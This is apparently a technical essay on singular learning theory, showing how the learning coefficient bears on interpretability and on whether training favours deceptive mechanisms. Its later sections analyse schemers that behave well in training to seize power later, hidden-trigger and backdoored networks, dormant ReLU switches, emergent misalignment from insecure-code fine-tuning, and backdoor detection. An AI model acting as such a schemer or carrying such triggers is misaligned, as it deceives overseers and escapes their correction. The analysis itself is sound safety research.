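For comparison, Wang and colleagues also reweighted the pairs by length alone, which did far worse. It overshot, raising Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy, and it reduced performance on a second benchmark much more than reweighting by susceptibility did. The study therefore showed that susceptibilities add something beyond an obvious rule about length, which the parentheses experiment had not shown.

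The intervention had one serious side effect. Easy accuracy fell by 44.1 percentage points on safety questions that the model should favour answering. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had been preferred to a short refusal. Patterning had sharply reduced the weight of these pairs, presumably in part because the preferred answer was much longer. When the researchers reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on Hard remained.

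Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not guarantee any of this. The changes were again far from small, and 5.3% of the weights were negative, so they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. Neither benchmark was a fully independent test, because they used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the gain, and had consulted the second benchmark when choosing their settings.

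Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, but the resulting weights could be reused in other models. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller Gemma model and by 13.6 in a larger one, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture.

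## Is the favoured mechanism easier to interpret?

Patterning can change which rule a network learns, but someone still has to examine the network to find out how it computes that rule. That work would be easier if the posterior tended to favour mechanisms that people can understand. It may do so to some extent, since mechanisms with a low λ often have few parts. But λ mainly measures how precisely the weights must be set, and a network can have many weights that need little precision and still be very hard to understand.

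### What makes a mechanism interpretable

A mechanism with few parts is easier to interpret because there is less to learn. It also helps if each part does only one thing. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so knowing that one is active reveals little about what the network is doing. People also need to be able to check a description of the mechanism, ideally by using it to predict what the network will do on new inputs.

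These aims can conflict. The look-up table for sums has a hundred entries, each with an obvious job. The loop has only a few parts, but they all depend on each other. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron-by-neuron account of a network, which is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, with units that have mixed roles.

### Where a low λ helps

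Separate branches of a noisy Turing machine produce separate blocks in the Hessian, which makes the structure visible but doesn't necessarily lower λ. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to expect a link between which mechanism is favoured and how easy it is to interpret. It argues heuristically that modular networks, whose parts interact little, are likely to be more degenerate.

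A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose that changing either weight a or weight b alone does not affect the output. If the two weights belong to parts that do not interact, changing both also has no effect, and they add nothing to λ. If the parts do interact, so that changing both weights shifts the output by ab, the excess loss is proportional to a²b² and the weights together add 1/2 to λ.

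But λ can also favour sharing weights. A part with ten precise weights adds 5 to λ even if the network uses it for two purposes, while two separate copies would add 10. Sharing is good for legibility if both purposes need the same calculation, but less so if the same weights do two unrelated jobs.

The best evidence that λ tracks something interpretable comes from Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They estimated λ for each attention head in a small language model with two attention layers and no other processing layers, by holding the rest of the network fixed and measuring how precisely that head's weights had to be set. In the second layer, heads with low estimates tended to follow simple rules, such as matching brackets or continuing a repeated phrase. Heads with high estimates had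 memorised common combinations of words and symbols, and their estimates tended to rise with the number of combinations memorised.

They also plotted each head's estimate throughout training. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types of head that the researchers had identified by other means. Changing the data revealed finer differences. Two heads that continue repeated phrases had almost the same estimate on the training text, but one had a much higher estimate on computer code. Removing that head harmed predictions most in passages with a lot of punctuation and special characters, as one would expect if it had specialised in code.

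Wang and colleagues trust the ordering of these estimates but not their exact values. The susceptibilities in the previous section are a later development of the same idea.

These results make λ a useful tool for finding structure, but they are weaker evidence that the posterior favours legible mechanisms. The heads in the 2024 study do different jobs, and matching brackets is simpler than remembering many phrases, regardless of the mechanism.

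The estimates for individual heads also don't add up to the whole network's λ. In the model y = abx with a true slope of 6, a has a coefficient of 1/2 when b is fixed, and so does b when a is fixed, but the coefficient for both together is still 1/2. We therefore can't use low estimates for individual heads to judge how strongly the posterior favours the network that contains them.

### Where a low λ does not help

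The flat directions that lower λ can make a network harder to interpret. If a weight can take any value without affecting the loss, its value in a network drawn from the posterior will be arbitrary. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this as an obstacle to interpretability, because weights that play no part in the computation may hide the structure of those that do. They propose a change of coordinates that partly removes this obstacle.

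In the gate model with ten inputs, the posterior strongly favours the shut gate, although a typical solution of that kind computes an elaborate sum of its inputs and then multiplies it by zero. The network with ten zero weights has nothing to compute and is at least as easy to understand. In this small model, a reader who notices the shut gate can ignore everything before it, but in a large network it is much harder to tell which weights are irrelevant.

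Redundancy causes a similar problem, because it can lower λ while adding machinery. By the error-correction bound, a program with 30 table entries that corrects any single misreading has a λ of at most 7.5 for those entries, while one with 20 unprotected entries has a λ of 10. So the shortest program need not have the lowest λ. Redundancy also makes the common test of removing one part at a time unreliable. If a program takes a majority vote of three runs, spoiling any one of them has no effect, so all three would look unimportant.

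A network can also solve a task without the structure a person would look for. The textbook way to process several kinds of bracket is to keep a stack, which is a list of the brackets still open, and compare each closing bracket with the latest one on it. A transformer could imitate this by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket, but Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that it can solve the task without doing so.

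They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Such a network must satisfy what they call a balance condition to predict optimally at every length. The condition requires the effects of the two brackets in a matched pair such as "()" to cancel, because inserting the pair into a string does not change what may follow. With a suitable final stage, the condition is also sufficient. Many attention patterns satisfy it, including one that gives every position equal weight.

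Wen and colleagues found that trained networks with at least 97% accuracy typically did not show the stack pattern. When they added a penalty that pushed attention towards balance, the networks did better on longer strings. This fits with the parentheses networks in the previous section, which lost little accuracy on familiar strings under uniform attention. Wen and colleagues did not compare values of λ. But the posterior spreads over all the patterns that predict equally well, and it concentrates on the stack-like ones only if they happen to be more degenerate.

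Even a single network can have many explanations that pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched all its subnetworks and found 85 that gave the right answers on their own. They could read each of these as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms, looked for each inside the network, and found perfect matches for both.

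The median number of subnetwork explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in those with five, and no network had exactly one. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, though the decline levelled off after four gates.

λ cannot choose between these explanations, because they all describe the same weights and those weights have only one λ. A preference for sparse explanations did not single one out either. A stricter test would presumably eliminate many of them, since the subnetwork search asked only whether a subnetwork worked by itself, not whether the full network relied on it.

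### Describing a trained network in fewer parts

Parameter decomposition aims directly at legibility. It leaves the trained network unchanged and looks for a short description of its weights. It treats the weights as one long list of numbers and splits this list into components that add up to the original. It tries to keep each component simple and to use as few as possible on each input. Braun and colleagues derived these aims from the principle of minimum description length, and their first version recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models. The method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) scaled better and tested components by weakening random combinations of them.

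In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a full language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into pieces that each read one direction of the input and write one direction of the output. A second network predicts which pieces matter at each position in a text. An adversary then weakens or deletes the other pieces in the most damaging combination it can find, and training penalises any change in the model's predictions. This is stricter than deleting all the supposedly unimportant pieces together, because deleting two pieces that cancel each other out has no effect, even though deleting only one of them would.

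About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position. Many had a recognisable role. One responded to the word "it", and another to words such as "and", "or" and "but".

To measure how easy the pieces were to interpret, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts on which a piece mattered and one on which it did not, then asked it to pick out the odd one. When they ignored weak effects, the pieces scored about as well as the units found by transcoders, which replace a network's layers with simpler functions. The method's clearer advantage was that it did not add extra pieces when given more room. With eight times as much room, it still used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces. Transcoders with more room used nearly all of it, often by splitting general units into narrower ones.

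The short description loses some of the model's ability. Keeping only the important pieces raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after about 8% to 12% of its training. The description was also fragile. The adversary changed the predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of difference after 20 steps of search, and by 40 after 320 steps. Pieces that the method labels unimportant can therefore change the predictions greatly in some combinations.

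Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limitation that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. They also know of no principled way to measure how simple a piece is.

### Training a network to be legible

Other researchers change the network itself. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with a similar training loss.

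One circuit with only 12 nodes and 9 connections determines whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes the two kinds, and an attention head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets. The average becomes diluted as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that very long lists would cause the model to make mistakes, and they did. Such lists also caused mistakes in ordinary networks of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the description of the circuit, because the researchers used it to predict a failure they had not seen.

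Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, lists scale and computing requirements as remaining obstacles.

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the difference in circuit size but found that pruning can produce a neat circuit that misrepresents the network. In one test, Drori pruned a model for the nonsense task of writing "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "she" or "he".

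In another test, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in sentences about two people of the same gender, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability close to zero. Drori blames the pruning for this, not the sparse training. Drori's pruning also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average values, which may give more faithful circuits.

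Sparse models also do better in a test that involves no pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted one weight at a time, asked a language model to write a short rule for where the deletion mattered, and checked the rule on ten new samples of text. They found reliable rules for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary version of the second model and 0.4% in a small Pythia model. Sparsity therefore seems to make weights easier to interpret, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable short rule.

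Training can also limit a network's activity instead of its weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer to be active at once. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 neurons and used them to predict which new passages would activate each one. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary network with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

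The legible network had to be wider than the ordinary one, which had only 1,024 neurons per layer. In the grokking experiments, the estimated λ grew in proportion to width, so a wide, legible network could well have a higher λ than the narrow one it replaces.

### What each approach counts as simple

These approaches disagree about what makes a network complicated:

| Approach | A weight that must be zero | A weight that can take any value | A part needed on 1% of inputs |
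| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low λ | Costs as much as any other precise weight | Free | Full cost |
| Weight sparsity | Free | Counts unless training sets it to zero | Full cost |
| Sparse activity | Not counted | Not counted | Counts only when active |
| Parameter decomposition | Free | Nearly free | About 1% of full cost |

The last column matters a lot for legibility. How often a network uses a part affects the steepness of the loss but not λ, so a rarely used part adds as much to λ as a constantly used one. Suppose two networks have the same outputs, but one has 100 parts and uses all of them on every input, and the other has 1,000 parts and uses 10 at a time. If each part is a single weight that must have a precise value, λ is 50 for the first network and 500 for the second.

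With enough data, the posterior overwhelmingly favours the first network. Someone who wants to understand the whole system might also prefer it, but someone who wants to explain one particular answer would have to follow 100 parts instead of 10. Parameter decomposition and sparse activity favour having few parts to follow for each answer. Weight sparsity favours having few connections in the whole network, while preferring a low λ favours weights that can tolerate errors.

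A designer can combine some of these preferences by fixing most of the weights at zero from the start. Those weights are then no longer parameters and add nothing to λ, so every network the posterior can favour is already sparse.

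## Is the favoured mechanism less likely to be deceptive?

One reason to want a legible network is to check whether it will keep behaving well after training. That check would matter less if the posterior already favoured mechanisms that keep behaving well. The main worry is a deceptive mechanism, which behaves well in training because doing so serves a different aim, and may behave differently elsewhere. The theory gives no general reason to expect the posterior to favour or avoid deceptive mechanisms. Which it does depends largely on how many parameters must have precise values for each mechanism to work, and nobody has worked that out for a real network.

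### When the losses are equal

If an honest mechanism A and a deceptive mechanism B give the same outputs on every training input, the odds formula reduces to

odds of B to A ≈ C × n^(λ_A − λ_B) × (log n)^(m_B − m_A)

If A and B have equal multiplicities and their λs differ by 3, the odds in favour of the one with the lower λ rise by a factor of a million between 10,000 and 1,000,000 observations.

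Exactly equal loss is a demanding assumption. Suppose B misbehaves on one training input in a million, and its loss there is higher by 5. Ten million observations will include about ten such inputs, which together add about 50 to B's free energy, and B's λ would have to be about 3.1 lower to offset that. The assumption therefore holds only if B's misbehaviour is limited to inputs that training practically never includes, such as those that clearly show the network is in public use.

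Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider a different case, in which the misaligned solution has a slightly higher loss but a lower λ. With a λ gap of 1,000 and a loss gap of 0.0001, the posterior would favour the misaligned solution until about 190 million observations. They argue that this could happen even if the training data single out the aligned behaviour perfectly. Human values involve many special cases and fine distinctions, so a rule of thumb that complies with them on most training inputs may need fewer effective parameters. They add that pruning or rounding a network to fit on a phone would make the problem worse, because it sacrifices some performance for lower complexity.

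The mechanism they describe is real, but they assume that the misaligned solution is simpler. Their main experimental support is Carroll and colleagues' work on transformers that first approached ridge regression and later memorised their training tasks. There, the solution with the lower estimated λ was the one that worked on new tasks, which a designer would probably have wanted.

### A program with a hidden trigger

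Deception involves some reasoning about training. A program that behaves well unless a trigger appears is easier to analyse, and the smallest example has two parameters:

f(x, t) = ax + ctx

Here t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and it is 0 in all the training data. The correct output is x, so training fixes a at 1, which gives λ = 1/2. The parameter c adds nothing to λ because it has no effect on any training output. A network with c = 0, which ignores the trigger, therefore has the same λ as one with c = 5, which multiplies its output by six when the trigger appears.

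The data carry no information about c, so its posterior equals its prior. If the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, c has an 8% probability of being within 0.1 of zero and about a 3 in 10 million probability of being within 0.1 of 5. The posterior therefore makes any particular large reaction to the trigger very unlikely, but it gives a 92% probability to a reaction larger than 0.1 in either direction.

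An elaborate hidden behaviour is less likely still. Suppose it needs each of 100 otherwise unused weights to fall within a particular tenth of its prior range. That multiplies the prior volume by 10⁻¹⁰⁰, whatever the value of n. At a million observations, λ would have to be about 17 lower to offset this factor. An unused part of a network drawn from the posterior is therefore likely to do something arbitrary on unfamiliar inputs, but very unlikely to contain a working plan. A hidden plan is more plausible if it reuses machinery the network needs in training anyway.

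Most networks have no separate input for a trigger, so they have to detect it from their ordinary inputs, and the detector has to stay off during training. How much complexity this adds depends on the kind of detector.

With ReLU neurons, the posterior can favour a dormant neuron with unknown effects outside the training range over an active neuron that provably has no effect. Suppose the network f(x) = ax + v × ReLU(wx − b) is trained to output x for inputs between −1 and 1. If b is greater than |w|, the neuron outputs zero on every training input, and still does when the weights change slightly. Then v, w and b are all free, so the neuron adds nothing to λ, which is 1/2. If the neuron is active anywhere in the training range, v must be zero, and λ is 1. The posterior odds in favour of the dormant neuron therefore grow as the square root of n. Under standard Gaussian priors, about 30% of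 the settings that keep the neuron off on every training input turn it on at x = 3, where v can raise or lower the output by an amount the training data doesn't constrain.

A smooth switch never closes completely. Suppose it lets through a fraction e^(−b) of a hidden output of size 1, where b is a weight. Keeping the added loss over the whole data set below about 1/2 requires b to be at least ½ log n, which is 4.6 at 10,000 observations and 6.9 at a million. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the probabilities of weights at least that large are about 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 400 billion. This probability falls faster than any inverse power of n, unless the network can build a sharper switch out of several neurons.

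Noisy Turing machines give yet another answer. The influence functions of Murfet and Troiani average over training inputs only, so if the trigger is a symbol that no training input contains, the rows of the table for that symbol seem to be free. But a misreading can write the symbol onto the tape in the middle of a run. Suppose that k different misreadings can do this, with small probabilities w₁ to w_k. If the program has a harmful response to the trigger, each of them spoils the output on its own and adds 1/2 to λ, for a total of k/2. If the program responds sensibly, they do harm only when the machine also misreads its response, with probability δ. The chance of a wrong output is then proportional to

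(w₁ + … + w_k) × δ

To keep this small, only δ has to be small, and that requirement adds 1/2 to λ when k is at least 2. With k = 5, the difference in λ is 2, so the odds in favour of the sensible program grow as n².

Here the posterior favours the safer program, because a trigger that internal errors can set off is a weakness even in training. This preference is weaker for a trigger like a long password. If the same misreading, which has probability w, must occur four times in one run to set off the trigger, the chance of setting it off is proportional to w⁴. The excess loss is then proportional to w⁸, which adds only 1/8 to λ.

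It is unclear whether neural networks have a similar bias. Murfet mentions "backup" attention heads, which take over when another head stops working, to Filan as a suggestive case. He also speculates that such a bias might lead agents trained by reinforcement learning to choose solutions that remain safe when they make mistakes. However, a bias towards robustness would protect whatever aim the agent has, including a bad one.

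### Does a deceptive mechanism have less to specify?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the case for expecting deception in a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*, which defines a schemer as a model that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. In the simplicity argument, as Belrose and Pope (2024) summarise it in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, almost any aim would give a schemer a reason to behave well in training, so its aim can be very simple. A model that is not a schemer needs a more specific aim, which takes more information to describe. On this argument, if training favours simplicity, it should favour schemers.

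This argument is usually about the length of programs or descriptions, but we can restate it for parameter volume. Suppose that the honest mechanism's aim depends on g independent directions in parameter space. Changing the aim would change the training outputs, so these directions add g/2 to λ. In the deceptive mechanism, the aim can vary without affecting those outputs, and adds nothing. But the deceptive mechanism also has to get from its aim to the conclusion that it should behave well for now, and this takes r further directions that must be precise. If everything else is the same,

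λ_A − λ_B = (g − r) / 2

If g is 10 and r is 4, the odds in favour of the deceptive mechanism grow as n³, while the honest one is favoured at the same rate if g is 4 and r is 10.

The simplicity argument assumes that g is larger than r, which could easily be wrong. A network that already represents what its users want might need only a few extra parameters to make that its aim. But r could also be small. A capable network has to be able to plan anyway, and its conclusion that it should behave well may hold by such a wide margin that small changes to the weights don't alter it. The reasoning would then add little to λ, however long it was, for the same reason that the switched-off ReLU neuron adds nothing.

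Belrose and Pope's main objection to the premise is that a network probably has no separate slot for its goal. They point out that keeping a general planner that could serve any aim is inefficient, and that training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules. On their view, an AI learns many habits suited to particular situations, and a goal is just a convenient way to describe the resulting behaviour. If this is right, the aim depends on the same weights as ordinary behaviour, so training determines it in both mechanisms and the deceptive one loses its advantage. The simplicity argument seems to depend mainly on whether particular networks store their goals separately, and general reasoning about simplicity won't settle that.

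They also argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. This argument concerns functions, and it resembles the penalty for a smooth switch. It is weaker if deployment differs from training in many obvious ways, because the change in behaviour could be gradual.

### Counting goals, functions or parameters

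Carlsmith's report also discusses a counting argument. According to this argument, only a few specific aims would make a model honest and successful in training, while a huge variety would make it a successful schemer, so without other information we should expect to get a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a weaker version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. Belrose and Pope report that he considers even this version "not especially principled".

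They reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost none of these functions gets even half of the other sums right, yet trained networks generalise.

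Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. The resulting networks classified the training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on a test set. They were often close in parameter space to ordinary networks, one of which scored 98.5% on the same test.

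A count means little unless we specify what to count. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we pick the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point on a random radius as the midpoint, and 1/4 if we pick the midpoint at random from the whole disc.

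The parody relies on counting functions, and Carlsmith's argument relies on counting goals. For a Bayesian neural network, a well-defined alternative is to weight by volume of parameter space under the prior. Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's post gave similar answers. Weighting by volume favours simple functions, as Mingard and colleagues found in small networks. The parody then fails, because networks would be expected to generalise.

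This supports counting as a method, but it doesn't show that the count favours schemers. Suppose an aim is a string of 20 bits, and only one of the roughly million possible strings is honest. If each string has the same volume, the other aims together have about a million times the volume of the honest one. As one commenter observed, this is the simplicity argument in another form, because counting every possible aim is the same as leaving the aim unspecified. But the factor of a million doesn't change with the number of observations, n. If a schemer also needs four extra parameters with precise values, its odds fall as 1/n². The two effects cancel at 1,000 observations, and at a million the odds favour the honest mechanism by a million to one. With continuous weights instead of bits, the advantage of an unspecified aim would also grow with n, as in the formula above.

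The success of deep learning is also weaker evidence against schemers than Belrose and Pope suggest. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, partly because networks reliably learn patterns that carry over to new data. But an honest mechanism and a deceptive one would both do well on new data similar to the training data, so doing well doesn't show which one a network has learned.

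An example from the discussion of their post shows the difference. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this, because going right failed in those episodes and so had a higher loss than collecting the coin. A deceptive agent that wanted to pass its training would collect the coin wherever it was, so moving the coin would not increase its loss.

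### Would the smallest circuit leave the deception out?

If deceptive reasoning takes extra computation, a strong preference for efficient programs might eliminate it. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether minimal circuits are free of "daemons", his word for programs that predict well only because this serves some aim of their own. A Boolean circuit is a set of simple logic gates connected without loops, and the minimal circuit for a task is the one with the fewest gates.

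The intuition is that a daemon has to work out whether it should predict well. In every case we care about, it concludes that it should, so a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and just predict well. This circuit would use fewer gates and could never decide against predicting well. Christiano found this plausible but could not prove it. A daemon's calculations might be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could find the part to remove, which rules out most of the obvious ways to construct the smaller circuit.

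Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that the smallest circuit that solves a task can be deceptive if two assumptions hold. The first is that, for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit works by searching for a good policy and then running it. The second is that the search finds a deceptive policy for at least one of these tasks. Hubinger then merges the tasks into a single task that starts at random in any of them. The smallest circuit for the merged task is the same circuit as before, so it is deceptive on part of that task. Keeping the circuit small does not force it to search for small policies.

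The merging step is sound, but it proves less than the title suggests. One commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception or of search, and shows only that finding a deceptive minimal circuit for one task is equivalent to finding one for a set of tasks. Another doubted the first assumption, because a circuit that already contained the right policies would not need to search for them. Hubinger replied that storing policies also takes gates. His example was finding the minimum of any convex (bowl-shaped) function, where it seems hard to do better than a step-by-step search.

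The debate is about program size, so Christiano's intuition doesn't carry over directly to λ. Replacing a calculation with its answer always saves gates, but it lowers λ only if the calculation needed precise parameters. A daemon's reasoning that it should predict well may add almost nothing to λ if it reaches that conclusion by a wide margin. The replacement could raise λ if the stored answer had to be exact and the calculation corrected its own errors.

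### Untrustworthy short programs

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out Christiano's argument that Solomonoff induction, which favours short programs, would give substantial weight to programs that try to manipulate its user. Very short programs can simulate whole universes with simple laws, and some of those universes would probably contain intelligent beings. If these beings understood that someone was using their universe to make predictions, they would have a reason to make the predictions accurate at first and then alter the ones that mattered to them.

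People disagree about this argument. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* asks how beings inside a computer program could work out who was using Solomonoff induction, given that it is uncomputable. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) somewhat revises an earlier view that an ideal predictor which takes such manipulation seriously is simply reasoning correctly.

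The argument has little bearing on the posterior of a neural network, whatever its merits. It needs a prior that ignores running time, and Christiano blames the problem on "too much compute", whereas a network performs a limited amount of calculation for each output and could not simulate a universe. The argument also ranks programs by length, which λ does not measure. Murfet tells Filan that Christiano and Hubinger have not justified the step from description length to the biases of trained networks, although their concern may still be right. Murfet also agrees with their critics that some people have become too alarmed by what is known about these biases.

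### Narrow and general misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, although it could have fit the training data by learning only to write insecure code.

Adding a small number of parameters to a model can change its behaviour broadly. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters, by training rank-1 adapters on only nine of its layers. Each adapter reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. So few parameters are presumably enough because the original model already represents most of what the new behaviour requires.

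The same group later trained a narrow version by penalising changes to the model's answers in other areas. The general version achieved a lower loss than the narrow one for a weight change of the same size, and was less sensitive to noise in the weights. One would expect both properties in a solution with more parameter volume around it, so this is the closest evidence so far for something like a razor acting on misaligned behaviour. But sensitivity to noise depends on steepness as well as on λ, and a difference in loss can favour the general version without any penalty for complexity.

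In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a narrower solution by changing the learning rate during fine-tuning. The conference abstract reports 29 schedules, all for one model and one kind of training data. No schedule combined a similar or lower training loss with better behaviour elsewhere. This suggests that ordinary training does not easily find the narrow solution, though 29 runs in a single setting can't show how much volume surrounds it.

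Zhang and colleagues also used the network's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to predict which test questions would bring out misaligned answers. So the original network largely determines how the new behaviour spreads. In Bayesian terms, it acts as a strong prior, so a preference measured in small networks with random starting weights may not apply to fine-tuning at all.

None of these models was deceptive. Their training data rewarded bad behaviour openly, and the models generalised from it. The same tendency to generalise could help when the data are good, since a model trained to be honest in a few areas might become honest in general. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are less optimistic, because others have found that further training easily undoes current safety fine-tuning. They worry that capabilities such as planning reflect deeper patterns in the data and would survive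 a change of circumstances better than good behaviour would.

### Backdoored networks

A backdoor is a trigger that an attacker has put into a network, for example by altering some of its training data. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* explains that researchers use backdoors to study deception because a backdoored model and a deceptive one both have to behave almost exactly like an ordinary model on the usual inputs.

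The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* proves that a defender can detect a backdoor's trigger with high confidence only if the probability that a random input sets it off is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that is similar to the number of parameters in a neural network. For a network with a billion parameters, the trigger would have to be much rarer than one input in a billion. Rare triggers are easier to catch because the defender trains several new models on the suspect model's answers and takes a majority vote. If the trigger hardly ever appears in those answers, the new models don't learn the hidden behaviour, and they disagree with the suspect model when the trigger does appear.

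This works because a particular hidden behaviour has so little prior probability that independent training runs won't reproduce it by chance. An unused part of a network is unlikely to contain a working plan for the same reason. But a deceptive mechanism that the posterior favoured would be likely to reappear in the new models, so the vote would fail to detect it. The theorem also doesn't cover whether the defender's calculation is computationally feasible.

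No one seems to have published an estimate of λ for a deceptive or backdoored network. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) probably comes closest. It discusses both backdoors and the local learning coefficient, but as background to a method for detecting outputs that a network produces by unusual internal processes.

Such an estimate would need careful interpretation. On clean data, the dormant parts of a backdoored network would add little or nothing to λ, so any difference from a clean network would come mainly from the switch. A ReLU switch with a wide margin might add nothing either, in which case the two networks could have the same λ. A backdoored network is also evidence only of what an attacker can build, because the attacker trains on data that include the trigger.
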